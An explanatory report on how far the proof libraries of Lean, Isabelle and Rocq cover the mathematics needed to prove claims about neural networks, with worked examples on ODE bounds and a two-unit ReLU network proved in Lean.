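# Do machine-checked proof libraries cover the mathematics needed to verify neural networks?

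## Proof assistants, their libraries and the claims one might prove about a learned system

A proof assistant is a computer program in which people, and increasingly AI systems, write mathematical definitions and proofs that the program checks step by step. The best known are Lean, Isabelle/HOL and Rocq (formerly Coq). Mathematicians use them to check long or intricate arguments, and engineers use them to prove that a chip or a piece of software behaves as designed. Nearly all users build on proof libraries, which are shared and maintained collections of definitions and theorems that new proofs can cite.

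Neural networks are a newer subject for such proofs. A network is a numerical function with anywhere from a few dozen to many billions of coefficients, which are set by training, and nobody can tell by reading them what the function will do on every input. A proof could settle questions that testing leaves open, such as whether a controller can ever steer a car off the road, if the mathematics needed to state and prove the answer is available. The developers of Lean write on their website that the main Lean library "likely has the mathematical foundations you need" for uses including AI safety verification. Whether they are right depends on the claim one wants to prove, because different claims can require very different mathematics.

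### What the kernel checks

Proof assistants offer conveniences such as flexible notation, search procedures and tactics, which are small programs that build part of a proof automatically. Any of these can contain bugs, so the assistant passes every finished proof to a kernel, the small part of the program that checks each step and that the user has to trust. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light, described in Harrison's *HOL Light*, has ten rules of inference. One takes a proof of s = t and a proof of t = u and returns a proof of s = u, and the others are about as simple. Every theorem in the system is derived from these ten rules, three axioms and the rules for introducing definitions. Lean's logic is richer, but according to *What is the kernel?*, an online guide for people who write independent checkers, a determined amateur could write a second implementation of its kernel.

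When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in force, but it may not mean what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove a network safe for all inputs between 0 and 1 but types both inequalities the wrong way round. The theorem then covers only inputs that are below 0 and above 1 at once. No such input exists, so the kernel will accept a proof of the theorem for any network.

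A formal proof can also rest on assumptions, which are statements taken as given. An assumption may appear in the theorem as a hypothesis, where any reader sees it, or sit in the background as an axiom. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms behind a theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, three of them are standard and harmless. If `sorryAx` appears in the list, the proof is incomplete, and any custom axiom needs its own justification. Heavy computation tends to add more axioms. Lean can run a calculation as compiled code, which is often much faster than evaluating it in the kernel and therefore tempting for a network with millions of multiplications. However, the result then enters the proof as an axiom, and the user must also trust the compiler. Since version 4.29.0, each such calculation gets a separate axiom, so a reader can at least count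 them.

### How a proof cites a library

The following theorem in Lean concerns the function max(t, 0), which returns t when t is positive and 0 otherwise.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem relu_mono (a b : ℝ) (h : a ≤ b) : max a 0 ≤ max b 0 :=
  max_le_max h le_rfl
```

The import line loads Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The code then names the theorem and introduces two real numbers, a and b, and a hypothesis h that a is at most b. The statement to prove follows the colon. The last line is the entire proof. It cites `max_le_max`, a library theorem that raising both arguments of a maximum cannot lower the result, and supplies the two inequalities the theorem requires, h and `le_rfl` (here, 0 ≤ 0). If the library lacked `max_le_max`, the author would have had to prove it first. That would take only a line or two, but proving a missing theorem of serious analysis can take far longer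 than the original proof. In longer arguments, authors mostly leave such steps to tactics. *Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics in Lean, explains that one of these, `linarith`, solves linear inequalities.

Volunteers maintain Mathlib, a single library for Lean that had 281,979 theorems in July 2026, according to the official count cited in *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026). Isabelle comes with a curated library, and more of its mathematics is in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a refereed collection that had 1,024 entries in August 2026, according to the Archive's *Statistics*. The most relevant library for Rocq is MathComp Analysis, which covers topology, derivatives, measure theory, integration and probability. Rocq (2026) published version 1.18.0 of it on 7 September. HOL Light comes with a substantial library of real and multivariate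 analysis, and Harrison reports that Intel used the system to verify floating-point algorithms for division and square root. The logics of these systems differ, so a user whose library lacks a theorem cannot simply cite it from another system.

### Feed-forward networks and the ReLU function

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Write x for the input, a list of numbers, and set h₀ = x. Each hidden layer k computes

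hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

where Wₖ is a matrix of weights, bₖ is a list of offsets, and ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, applies max(t, 0) to every entry. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU and returns N(x) = Wₘhₘ₋₁ + bₘ. Training adjusts the weights and offsets. Afterwards they are fixed numbers, and N is an explicit function.

A ReLU network is also a piecewise linear function. Each unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, and once we fix which units do which, the network is a linear formula. Take the network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) with inputs between 0.9 and 1.1. By the theorem `relu_mono`, the first unit lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 0 and 0.1, so the output lies between 0.8 and 1.1. Splitting into cases gives the exact range. For x up to 1, the second unit outputs zero and N(x) = x, while for larger x the output is x − (x − 1) = 1, so the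 range is 0.9 to 1. With n units there can be as many as 2ⁿ cases, so this work is usually done by a network verifier, an automatic program that decides or bounds a property of a trained network outside a proof assistant. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) explains that many verifiers encode the network and the desired property as mostly linear constraints and search through the cases cleverly.

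### Three tests of coverage

A library can "have" a piece of mathematics in three senses. It can contain the definitions needed to state a claim, contain the relevant theorem in a form general enough for the problem, and let the user apply that theorem to concrete numbers and get a concrete answer. A library can do the first two well and the third badly.

One example is the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, the basic existence theorem for ordinary differential equations, which give the velocity f(t, x) of a system at every time t and state x. Suppose that, within distance a of the starting state x₀, the velocity has magnitude at most L, varies continuously with time, and changes at most in proportion to changes in x. Mathlib's *Picard-Lindelöf (Cauchy-Lipschitz) Theorem* then proves that a solution through x₀ exists for any length of time T with L·T ≤ a, even in infinite-dimensional spaces. A companion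 page, Mathlib's *Existence and uniqueness of solutions to ODEs* (June 2026 copy), adds that the solution is unique under similar conditions.

Suppose that a system obeys x′ = −x from x(0) = 1, and that a safety argument needs x(½) to lie between 0.60 and 0.61. Lean can express this claim. The theorem also applies, because the speed is at most 2 within distance 1 of the start, so a solution exists up to time ½. But it gives neither a value for x(½) nor an interval containing it. Here the user can recognise the solution as e^(−t) and estimate e^(−½) ≈ 0.607 separately. Most nonlinear systems have no such formula, and a user who has only the existence theorem cannot prove the bounds that the safety argument needs.

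Isabelle users have had more help here. The Archive entry by Immler (2026), *Ordinary Differential Equations*, proves the same theorem and comes with algorithms that compute enclosures, regions that provably contain the true solution. Immler has run them on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model famous for chaotic behaviour. Lean users gained a comparable tool in October, when Wang, Mischaikow and Gameiro (2026), in *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method*, described a separate library on top of Mathlib that turns numerical approximations into theorems. Its principle is visible in the equation x² − 2 = 0. Start from the guess 1.4, where the error is −0.04 and the slope is 2.8. The method combines the error, the slope and the rate at which the slope changes into a polynomial, here

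p(r) = r²/1.4 − r + 0.04/2.8.

If p is negative at some radius r, exactly one solution lies within r of the guess. At r = 0.02, p is about −0.005, so the equation has exactly one root between 1.38 and 1.42, and the check used only fractions. For a differential equation, the unknown is an infinite list of power-series coefficients instead of one number, but the check still consists of finitely many inequalities between rational numbers. Wang and colleagues carry out this check for the Lorenz system.

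Other Lean projects take numerical bounds from external programs. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a project on improving constants in analysis in which Lean checks the logic of the proof and Arb, an external library for interval arithmetic, supplies the numerical bounds. Those bounds are assumptions as far as Lean's kernel is concerned, however reliable Arb may be. *DSLean* (2026) avoids such assumptions for simpler problems. It uses an external program, Gappa, which finds bounds on an expression and writes a certificate, data that makes checking the bounds easier than finding them. The tool then translates the certificate into a Lean proof that needs no extra axioms.

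### What one might want to prove

The claims people would like to prove about learned systems fall into roughly five kinds.

| Claim | What the theorem would assert | Mathematics it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | For every input in a given small region, the output stays within stated limits | Linear inequalities, case splits, exact arithmetic on many coefficients |
| Closed-loop safety | The physical process that the network steers never reaches a forbidden state | Differential equations, invariants, stability |
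| Generalisation | With high probability, the error on new data is close to the error on the training data | Probability, concentration inequalities |
| Convergence of training | The training procedure approaches a good solution, or at least a point where the error stops falling | Optimisation, stochastic approximation |
| Behaviour of the running program | The output on real hardware stays within a stated distance of the ideal network's output | Computer arithmetic, bounds on rounding error |

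Local robustness requires the least theory. A larger network follows the same pattern as the one above, with more cases and coefficients, but the theorems stay elementary.

A closed-loop system consists of a controller and the process it steers, each affecting the other over time. Daggitt and colleagues split a safety claim about such a system into two claims, one that the network N has some property ψ and the other that the system is safe with any controller f that has ψ. In their example, a car drives along a straight road in a crosswind, and ψ requires the controller's output plus 2x − y to be less than 1.25 in absolute value whenever two successive position readings x and y are at most 3.25 in absolute value. A network verifier can decide whether N has this property. The second claim is proved in a proof assistant, and for systems that move in continuous time, that proof uses the theory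 of differential equations.

Claims about generalisation are probabilistic. If a fixed network's error on each example lies between 0 and 1, and we test it on n independent examples, then Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average test error differs from the true average by more than ε. The bound is 2·exp(−2nε²), or about 0.0007 for 10,000 examples and ε = 0.02. Hoeffding's inequality is a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. This bound does not cover the examples used in training, because training selected the network for doing well on them. A theorem about training data has to bound the difference between the average error on those data and the true average simultaneously for every network that training might have selected, which requires considerably more mathematics.

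Proofs about training deal with a random process. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, repeats the step θ ← θ − η·g, where θ lists all the weights, g is an estimate of the error's slope from a few randomly chosen examples, and η is a small step size. Classical convergence proofs use shrinking step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. They also use martingales, which are random sequences with no expected drift. *Lean for PDEs* (Degenne and Rothgang, 2025) lists discrete-time martingales among the things Mathlib already had.

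So far the network has been a function on exact real numbers. Programs, however, round after almost every operation. In the common 32-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. A theorem about the exact network therefore may not hold for the program. In February 2026 *DSLean* still noted a lack of developed Lean results on floating-point numbers. By September *FloatLib* (2026) offered verified floating-point arithmetic in Lean, but no automatic analysis of rounding across a whole program. A theorem can also fail to apply to the program for more mundane reasons. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for defining and verifying networks inside Lean, gives examples such as a robustness certificate that uses the wrong padding convention and so holds for a different computation from the one the program performs.

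A gap in a library need not prevent any of these proofs. Someone can fill it, as Wang and colleagues did for numerical solutions in Lean, though this takes time. Another option is to assume the missing result and accept a weaker guarantee, or to move to a proof assistant whose library has it. For each kind of claim, we therefore need to find out which of the three tests today's libraries pass for the mathematics involved, and whether any failure has stopped people from proving the claim or only made the proof more work.

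## What the libraries contain, by their maintainers' own lists

*Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) lists 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors for Mathlib as of August 2026. Slides by Degenne and Rothgang from October 2025 listed 230,000 theorems, 116,000 definitions and 650 contributors, so the number of theorems grew by almost a quarter in ten months. The group that checks new material grew more slowly, from 53 reviewers to 60. Of those 60, 28 are maintainers, who can accept contributions into the library, up from 26.

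Such totals are a poor guide to coverage, partly because software generates many of the entries. They are also hard to compare across systems. Huch (2025), in *Size of lean/mathlib*, set out to compare the eight proof assistants he knew to have libraries of more than a million lines, including Isabelle, Lean and Rocq. He planned to search the source files for keywords and leave out automatically generated theorems. Lists of what a library contains or lacks in a particular field are more informative, though they go out of date quickly and reflect the interests of whoever wrote them.

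### The theorems missing in 2024

In his February 2024 talk *What's missing in Mathlib?*, Kudryashov (2024) named results missing from the library, including Peano's existence theorem, the Cauchy–Kovalevskaya theorem, the fixed-point theorems of Brouwer and Schauder, and the stable manifold theorem. He had himself added the library's theorems on ordinary differential equations, with uniqueness of solutions in January 2020 and existence in November 2021.

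Peano's theorem states that the equation x′ = f(x) has at least one solution near the starting time whenever f is continuous and x has finitely many components. There can be several solutions. For example, x′ = √x with x(0) = 0 has the solutions x = 0 and x = t²/4 for t ≥ 0. Mathlib still lacked the theorem in November 2026, according to lean-eval's *Peano existence theorem for ODEs*. Lean-eval is a benchmark of hard theorems for AI provers, and its *Problems* explains that the organisers choose problems that Mathlib's existing definitions mostly suffice to state. A Lean user can therefore state Peano's theorem but has no proof in Mathlib to cite. Mathlib does have the main ingredient for a proof, the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, which guarantees that a suitable family of approximate solutions contains a convergent sequence.

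This gap matters little for the closed-loop systems described above. A function is Lipschitz if its output changes at most in proportion to its input, with some constant L as the factor. A ReLU network N is Lipschitz because it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces. Suppose that the velocity f(x, u) of the physical process is Lipschitz in the state x, with constant L₁, and in the control signal u, with constant L₂. With the network in charge, the velocity is f(x, N(x)), and for any two states x and y

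|f(x, N(x)) − f(y, N(y))| ≤ (L₁ + L₂·L)·|x − y|.

The closed loop then meets the main condition of the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which is in Mathlib and gives uniqueness as well as existence. Peano's theorem would help only where the velocity is continuous but not Lipschitz. Readers cannot tell from a list of missing theorems whether a given proof needs any of them.

Brouwer's theorem, that every continuous map of a closed ball into itself has a fixed point, was close to entering Mathlib in June 2026. The notes in lean-eval's *Schauder fixed-point theorem* mention an open pull request, a proposed addition awaiting review. Isabelle's analysis library already has the theorem, translated from HOL Light. The file header of *Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* credits the translation to Robert Himmelmann. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) gives a complete Lean proof outside Mathlib,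 then proves that finite games have Nash equilibria, another item on Kudryashov's list.

Schauder's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's to compact convex sets in infinite-dimensional spaces, and people working on partial differential equations have asked for it. Four AI provers proved it for lean-eval between 26 May and 1 June 2026, but Mathlib had no pull request for it. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* links to proofs only where they are public, and other Lean users cannot cite an unpublished proof.

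The stable manifold theorem describes a repeated map near a fixed point. Under the map (x, y) ↦ (x/2, 2y), for example, points on the x-axis approach the origin and all others eventually move away. The theorem guarantees that the points that stay close and converge to the fixed point form a smooth surface whenever the map's linear approximation has no eigenvalue of absolute value 1. lean-eval's *Local stable/unstable sets at a hyperbolic fixed point (set-level Hadamard–Perron)*, posed in June 2026, is a weaker version. A solution must give the set of points that converge to the fixed point and the set that converge to it under backward iteration, and prove that the two sets meet only at the fixed point. It need not prove smoothness, so it would not fill Kudryashov's gap.

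The Cauchy–Kovalevskaya theorem gives solutions of partial differential equations when the equation and its initial data have convergent power series. In October 2025 Degenne and Rothgang listed 22 well-known theorems, and this was one of five that, as far as they knew, nobody had formalised. By August 2026 Rothgang no longer listed it as unformalised. In these slides, "formalised" means formalised in any proof assistant, and the formalised theorems include the odd order theorem, which a team proved in Rocq in 2012. The change therefore does not show that Mathlib now has the Cauchy–Kovalevskaya theorem.

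A theorem may be missing from Mathlib even if Kudryashov's list doesn't include it. His list has many entries on dynamical systems and complex analysis but none on convex optimisation, numerical linear algebra or statistics. It covers control theory only through related results, such as the stable manifold theorem.

### Ordinary differential equations in three systems

All three systems have some version of the Picard–Lindelöf theorem. In February 2025, Yin asked other Lean users what the other systems' libraries contained, to find out whether Yin and Kudryashov's own work was new (*ODEs in Coq/Isabelle/*, Yin 2025). A reply pointed them to Immler's papers. A year later, Yin and Kudryashov (2026) published a comparison in *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean*.

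According to this comparison, Makarov and Spitters proved the theorem in Rocq for equations with one real unknown. In Isabelle, Immler and Hölzl proved it for any finite number of unknowns and added Euler's method, which approximates a solution by short straight steps. Immler and Traut then proved that the solution depends differentiably on its starting point, and Immler and Tan proved the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem about the long-run behaviour of systems in the plane.

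Lean has the most general version, in which the unknown can lie in any Banach space, including infinite-dimensional spaces of functions. Yin and Kudryashov extend the results to manifolds, or curved spaces, such as the set of orientations of a rigid body. Their work is about 2,500 lines of Lean. By February 2026 Mathlib had accepted parts of it, and reviewers were still looking at the rest.

In May 2026 Lean was still behind Isabelle on how a solution varies with its starting point, which matters to anyone who has to follow a whole region of starting states at once. Yin (2026), in *ODE to Joy*, describes a proof in progress. It treats the whole solution curve α as the unknown in an equation T(x, α) = 0, where

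T(x, α)(t) = x + ∫₀ᵗ f(α(u)) du − α(t),

and x is the starting point. The implicit function theorem then makes α a smooth function of x, if the derivative of T with respect to α is invertible. The result will be more general than Isabelle's, because it covers Banach spaces and derivatives of every order. Yin's wish list for the library includes the rest of this proof, which needs results on linear differential equations, and also equations of higher order. Another entry on it is to start writing down concrete problems.

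### From an existence theorem to a number

In the earlier example, x′ = −x with x(0) = 1, the existence theorem alone is not enough to prove that x(½) lies between 0.60 and 0.61. But Mathlib's uniqueness proof uses Grönwall's inequality, and with some work a user can derive these bounds from that inequality.

Grönwall's inequality compares two curves that approximately solve the same equation. Suppose that they start at most δ apart, that their errors in velocity add up to at most ε, and that the velocity is Lipschitz with constant K > 0. After time t, the curves are at most

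δ·e^(Kt) + (ε/K)·(e^(Kt) − 1)

apart. For the example, compare the true solution with the polynomial

p(t) = 1 − t + t²/2 − t³/6 + t⁴/24.

x and p both start at 1, so δ = 0. To satisfy the equation, the polynomial's velocity would have to equal −p(t). It differs from that by t⁴/24, which is at most 1/384 up to time ½. Here K = 1, and e^(½) is less than 1.65, so x(½) lies within 0.65/384, or about 0.0017, of p(½) ≈ 0.6068. This puts x(½) between 0.605 and 0.609, as the safety argument requires. The calculation does not use the exact solution e^(−t), so the same method works for equations whose solutions have no such formula.

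The same work is laborious for a realistic controller, because the user needs a good approximation over the whole period and a proved bound on its error, and usually has to cover many starting states. The bound also grows exponentially with the length of the period. With K = 10 and a period of 5, it is about 5 × 10²⁰ times ε.

Isabelle users can leave such calculations to Immler's algorithms. Yin and Kudryashov write that their work has no computational part and follows Mathlib's preference for generality. The infinite-dimensional version has no advantage for an ordinary vehicle or robot, whose state is a finite list of numbers, and Isabelle's narrower theorem with its algorithms is more useful there. Lean users who want computed enclosures have to go outside Mathlib, for instance to the recent package by Wang and colleagues.

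### Partial differential equations and stochastic calculus

Partial differential equations describe quantities that vary in space as well as time, such as heat in a metal plate. Degenne and Rothgang reported in October 2025 that Mathlib had no file on them. Its differential calculus was probably enough to write such an equation down, but it had no theorem about solving any class of them. It also lacked Sobolev spaces, in which most modern theory looks for solutions. These spaces admit functions with kinks by using weak derivatives. A function g is the weak derivative of u on an interval if

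∫ u·φ′ = −∫ g·φ

for every smooth φ that vanishes near the ends. The function |x| has no ordinary derivative at 0, but its weak derivative is −1 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right.

The finite element method relies on this, because it assembles approximate solutions from pieces that meet at kinks. The usual error bounds for the method measure distance in a Sobolev space, so a Lean user would have to define the space before stating such a bound. In February 2026 Rothgang wrote in *Differential equations recommendation*, a forum thread started by Dvořák (2026), that work on defining Sobolev spaces was under way.

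Stochastic calculus describes systems under continuous random disturbance, such as a vehicle in gusty wind. The standard model of the disturbance is Brownian motion, a random continuous path B that starts at 0. Its change over a period of length s is independent of the past and has a normal distribution with variance s. Brownian paths are too rough for ordinary integration, so integrals against them need a separate definition. The Itô integral of φ against B is a limit of sums of terms φ(tₖ)·(B(tₖ₊₁) − B(tₖ)). It follows different rules from ordinary calculus. For example, the integral of B against itself from 0 to T is ½B(T)² − ½T instead of ½B(T)².

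Mathlib had neither Brownian motion nor the Itô integral in October 2025. Coelho (2026), in *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4*, reports that by November 2026 it had a definition of pre-Brownian motion, which has the right probabilities but possibly discontinuous paths. A separate Lean package by Degenne and collaborators contained Brownian motion itself, but some of its proofs were unfinished. Users who needed more had to build it or assume it. Coelho cites StochBench, a set of 450 graduate problems on random processes in Lean. Of these, 336 take the properties they need as hypotheses because tools such as the Itô integral were missing.

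### A library that grades its own theorems

Coelho's library, MathFin, builds on Mathlib and the Brownian motion package. It constructs the Itô integral and proves Itô's formula, the chain rule of stochastic calculus. It also proves that stochastic differential equations with Lipschitz coefficients have unique solutions, though in a sense that does not yet give a continuous path over long periods. Lean users could cite all of this in November 2026, but none of it was in Mathlib, so an inventory of Mathlib understates what is available to them.

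Each of MathFin's 804 catalogued results also has a grade. A "full" entry proves the mathematical claim itself, a "library wrapper" restates a theorem from Mathlib or the Brownian motion package, and a "reduced core" proves something narrower than its name suggests. Coelho counts 766 full entries, 18 wrappers and 20 reduced cores, which sum to 804. The project's June 2026 README, formal-mathfin's *Mathematical finance, formally verified*, gave a total of 297, but the rows of its table (259 full entries, 18 wrappers and 17 reduced cores) sum to 294. Its text counted 280 full entries and wrappers together, which implies 262 full entries and matches the total of 297, so the table was probably out of date by three.

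Eleven of the 20 reduced cores prove hardly anything, though all eleven would appear in a list of theorem names. In Lean, a structure is a bundle of data and properties. A structure can contain a Brownian motion and the property that its path has no derivative anywhere, and an author can then "prove" that such paths have no derivative by reading the property back out. The kernel accepts this, and `#print axioms` does not reveal it, because the missing mathematics is a hypothesis rather than an axiom. MathFin's general version of Girsanov's theorem, which describes how a change of probabilities alters the drift of a random path, has this form, as do five theorems on Markov chains, including convergence to equilibrium.

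A full grade is no guarantee either. One of MathFin's theorems concerns a model that divides a period T into n steps of length Δ = T/n, in each of which a share price rises or falls by a fixed factor. As n grows, the model's price for an option approaches that of the Black–Scholes formula. The theorem assumed that no trader can make a riskless profit in the model, for every n. In the standard form of the model, this means

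e^(−σ√Δ) < e^(rΔ) < e^(σ√Δ),

where r is the interest rate and σ measures how much the price fluctuates. But "every n" included n = 0. Lean defines T/0 as 0, which turns the condition into 1 < 1 < 1. No market could satisfy the hypothesis, so the theorem was true and useless.

The project's automatic checks missed the error, and Coelho found it by reading the statement. The corrected version starts at n = 1. Taking logarithms reduces the condition to |r|√Δ < σ. Because n is at least 1, Δ is at most T, so the condition holds whenever |r|√T < σ. The library now includes a proof of this. Anyone who relies on an inventory runs the same risk, because an entry can be fully proved and still not apply to anything.

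### The fields side by side

The available account of what Isabelle covers beyond differential equations is old and informal. After an October 2020 magazine article about Lean, a user asked on the Isabelle forum whether Isabelle had an equivalent of Lean's list of undergraduate topics. Manuel Eberl, a contributor to Isabelle's Archive, knew of none, but thought from memory that Isabelle covered real and complex analysis, ordinary differential equations and probability well, and had little or nothing on partial differential equations, statistics and optimisation. Mohammad Abdulaziz objected that Isabelle had the simplex algorithm for linear optimisation and several graph algorithms, and that Green's theorem was of some help with partial differential equations. Eberl replied that he had meant linear, convex and nonlinear optimisation. Later additions to the Archive may well have filled some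 of these gaps.

The table sets the fields against the three tests of coverage.

| Field and library | Date | Can users state claims? | Can they cite the main theorems? | Can they get concrete numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary differential equations, Mathlib | May–Nov 2026 | Yes | Existence and uniqueness, but not yet smooth dependence on the start | By hand, or with a separate package |
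| Ordinary differential equations, Isabelle | Feb 2026 | Yes | Yes, in finite dimensions | Yes, with verified algorithms |
| Ordinary differential equations, Rocq | Feb 2026 | Yes, for one unknown | Picard–Lindelöf for one unknown | In principle, since the proof is constructive |
| Partial differential equations, Mathlib | Oct 2025–Feb 2026 | Partly, without Sobolev spaces | No | No |
| Partial differential equations, Isabelle | About 2020 | Little | Green's theorem, but no solution methods | No |
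| Stochastic calculus, Mathlib | Nov 2026 | Barely | No | No |
| Stochastic calculus, separate Lean packages | Nov 2026 | Yes | Many, with some restrictions | Formulas for some quantities |
| Linear optimisation, Isabelle | About 2020 | Yes | Some | Simplex algorithm |
| Convex optimisation and statistics, Isabelle | About 2020 | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |

The libraries are weakest in the column for concrete numbers, with the clear exception of Isabelle's differential equations. Claims about a trained network or a particular controller usually depend on what that column covers, because they concern specific weights and limits. Generalisation theorems depend more on which theorems the library already contains, particularly concentration inequalities.

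### Why applied fields lag behind

Contributors mostly formalise what interests them, and fewer of them have worked on applied fields. Yin and Kudryashov write that dynamical systems and differential geometry have attracted less attention than algebra and category theory. Dvořák started a thread looking for a self-contained Lean library from which to learn about differential equations, and Rothgang replied that he would be positively surprised if one existed. He said this was partly because nobody had done the work and partly because analysis in Mathlib was less developed than some areas of algebra. He and Degenne had taught Lean at a workshop on differential equations in October 2025, which gave them better ideas about what to do next but did not lead to a group project aimed at Mathlib.

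Mathlib's preference for general theorems also has a drawback. In the same thread, Kevin Buzzard recalled wanting sine and cosine in Lean in 2017 so that he could solve y″ = −y, as his first-year students do. Other contributors told him they did not want a separate theory of functions of one variable, because it was a special case of a much more general theory that nobody had written yet. Mathlib eventually got the general theory, but Buzzard doubts he could solve the equation with it.

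The user can still solve the equation by writing v for y′, which turns it into the first-order system y′ = v, v′ = −y. The velocity of this system is Lipschitz, so by the uniqueness theorem a·cos t + b·sin t is the only solution with y(0) = a and v(0) = b. But the user has to know how to restate the problem in the library's terms, and an engineer looking for a theorem on second-order equations would not find one under that name. Rothgang gives other examples of mathematics that Mathlib states in different terms. Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space, because it treats vector spaces as a case of modules, and it works with abstract linear maps more than with matrices. That preference suits algebra better than it suits neural networks, whose weights are given as matrices.

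The preference does help elsewhere. Yin and Kudryashov say Mathlib's unity made their proofs much easier, and they note that Immler and Tan found it a major challenge to combine large Isabelle libraries that different people had developed separately. Mathlib's contributors also choose classical proofs over constructive ones. A classical proof can establish that a solution exists without showing how to compute it, which helps explain why Lean does so much better on existence theorems than on numerical computation.

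Some of the lag comes from the subject itself. Ordinary differential equations all fit the form x′ = f(t, x), so one existence theorem covers most of them. Partial differential equations come in many types that need different techniques, and no single theorem covers most of them. Much of analysis also depends on long chains of prerequisites. For example, Schauder's fixed-point theorem is usually proved from Brouwer's, and one proof of Brouwer's uses Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial result that was only partly in Mathlib in June 2026.

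Rothgang calls Mathlib's scope controversial and names its maintainers' expertise and review capacity as practical limits. He advises contributors to start small and to aim in the medium term for 100 to 200 lines at a time. MathFin, by comparison, has about 158,000 lines. Other Lean projects, such as LeanPool, collect large pieces of mathematics outside Mathlib. Rothgang compares LeanPool to Isabelle's Archive. It allows duplicate or conflicting definitions, so someone who wants to combine two of its packages may first have to prove that their definitions agree.

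## Machine-checked proofs about a single trained network

Proving a claim about a trained network's output on a bounded set of inputs means calculating with concrete numbers, the libraries' weakest area. But for a ReLU network, the calculation consists of adding, multiplying and comparing fractions, which Lean, Isabelle and Rocq can all do.

### A network with two hidden units

Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let

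h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ + h₂.

We want to prove that y ≤ 1. No smaller bound holds, because at x₁ = 1 the hidden units equal 1 − x₂ and x₂, which add up to 1.

The simplest method computes an interval for each quantity in turn. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, and y ≤ 2. This bound is too weak because the method doesn't account for the inputs that the units share. The two units can't both reach 1, since the first does so only when x₂ = 0 and the second only when x₂ = 1.

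A linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. It replaces each ReLU with linear inequalities that the true values satisfy. If s lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the graph of ReLU(s) consists of two line segments that meet at the origin. The smallest convex region that contains both is a triangle, whose upper edge gives

ReLU(s) ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l).

In *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, Gokavarapu (2025) derives this inequality and shows that dropping it would enlarge the region. Here l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. Adding these cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁ + ½ ≤ 1.5. This is the best bound the triangles can give, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = ½ they allow both units to be ¾, although the true values are ½.

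To close the remaining gap, we split into cases by which units are active, meaning they have positive input. We suppose that y > 1 and write every inequality with zero on the right, so that x₁ ≤ 1, for example, becomes 1 − x₁ ≥ 0. The table gives a multiplier for each inequality.

| Active units | Formula for y | y > 1 | x₁ ≤ 1 | x₂ ≥ 0 | x₂ ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
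| Only h₁ | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only h₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only h₁ is active, the weighted sum is (x₁ − x₂ − 1) + (1 − x₁) + x₂, which equals 0. But the assumption y > 1 makes the sum greater than 0, a contradiction. The rows for "both" and "only h₂" work the same way, and the last row immediately gives −1 > 0. So y ≤ 1 in every case.

This proof does not need the inequalities that define the cases, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, but other proofs do. For instance, to prove y ≥ 0 in the case where y = 2x₁ − 1, we add x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0. We could also have used one fewer case. When h₁ = 0, the interval bound h₂ ≤ 1 already gives y ≤ 1, so we did not need to split on the second unit. Much of the speed of network verifiers comes from avoiding unnecessary splits like this one.

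### Farkas' lemma

The multipliers in the table are an instance of Farkas' lemma. Write a system of linear inequalities as Av ≤ b, where v lists the unknowns. The lemma states that the system has no solution exactly when there is a list of non-negative multipliers λ with

λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

It is easy to prove that the system has no solution if suitable multipliers λ exist. If v were a solution, multiplying the inequalities by λ and adding them would give 0 = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb < 0. The converse, that suitable multipliers exist whenever there is no solution, is harder to prove. A program that checks multipliers needs only the first direction, but the converse matters to people who write verifiers because it guarantees that there are multipliers to find.

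A list of multipliers is therefore a certificate. An untrusted program can search for it with fast, inexact arithmetic, and a checker can then check it with exact arithmetic. If the coefficients are fractions, the multipliers can be fractions too. Gokavarapu also proves that with d unknowns, d + 1 non-zero multipliers are always enough. The table has two unknowns and uses at most three non-zero multipliers.

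In Lean, the complete theorem about the network looks like this.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem net_le_one (x₁ x₂ : ℝ) (h1 : x₁ ≤ 1) (h2 : 0 ≤ x₂) (h3 : x₂ ≤ 1) :
    max (x₁ - x₂) 0 + max (x₁ + x₂ - 1) 0 ≤ 1 := by
  rcases max_cases (x₁ - x₂) 0 with ⟨h, _⟩ | ⟨h, _⟩ <;>
  rcases max_cases (x₁ + x₂ - 1) 0 with ⟨k, _⟩ | ⟨k, _⟩ <;>
  linarith
```

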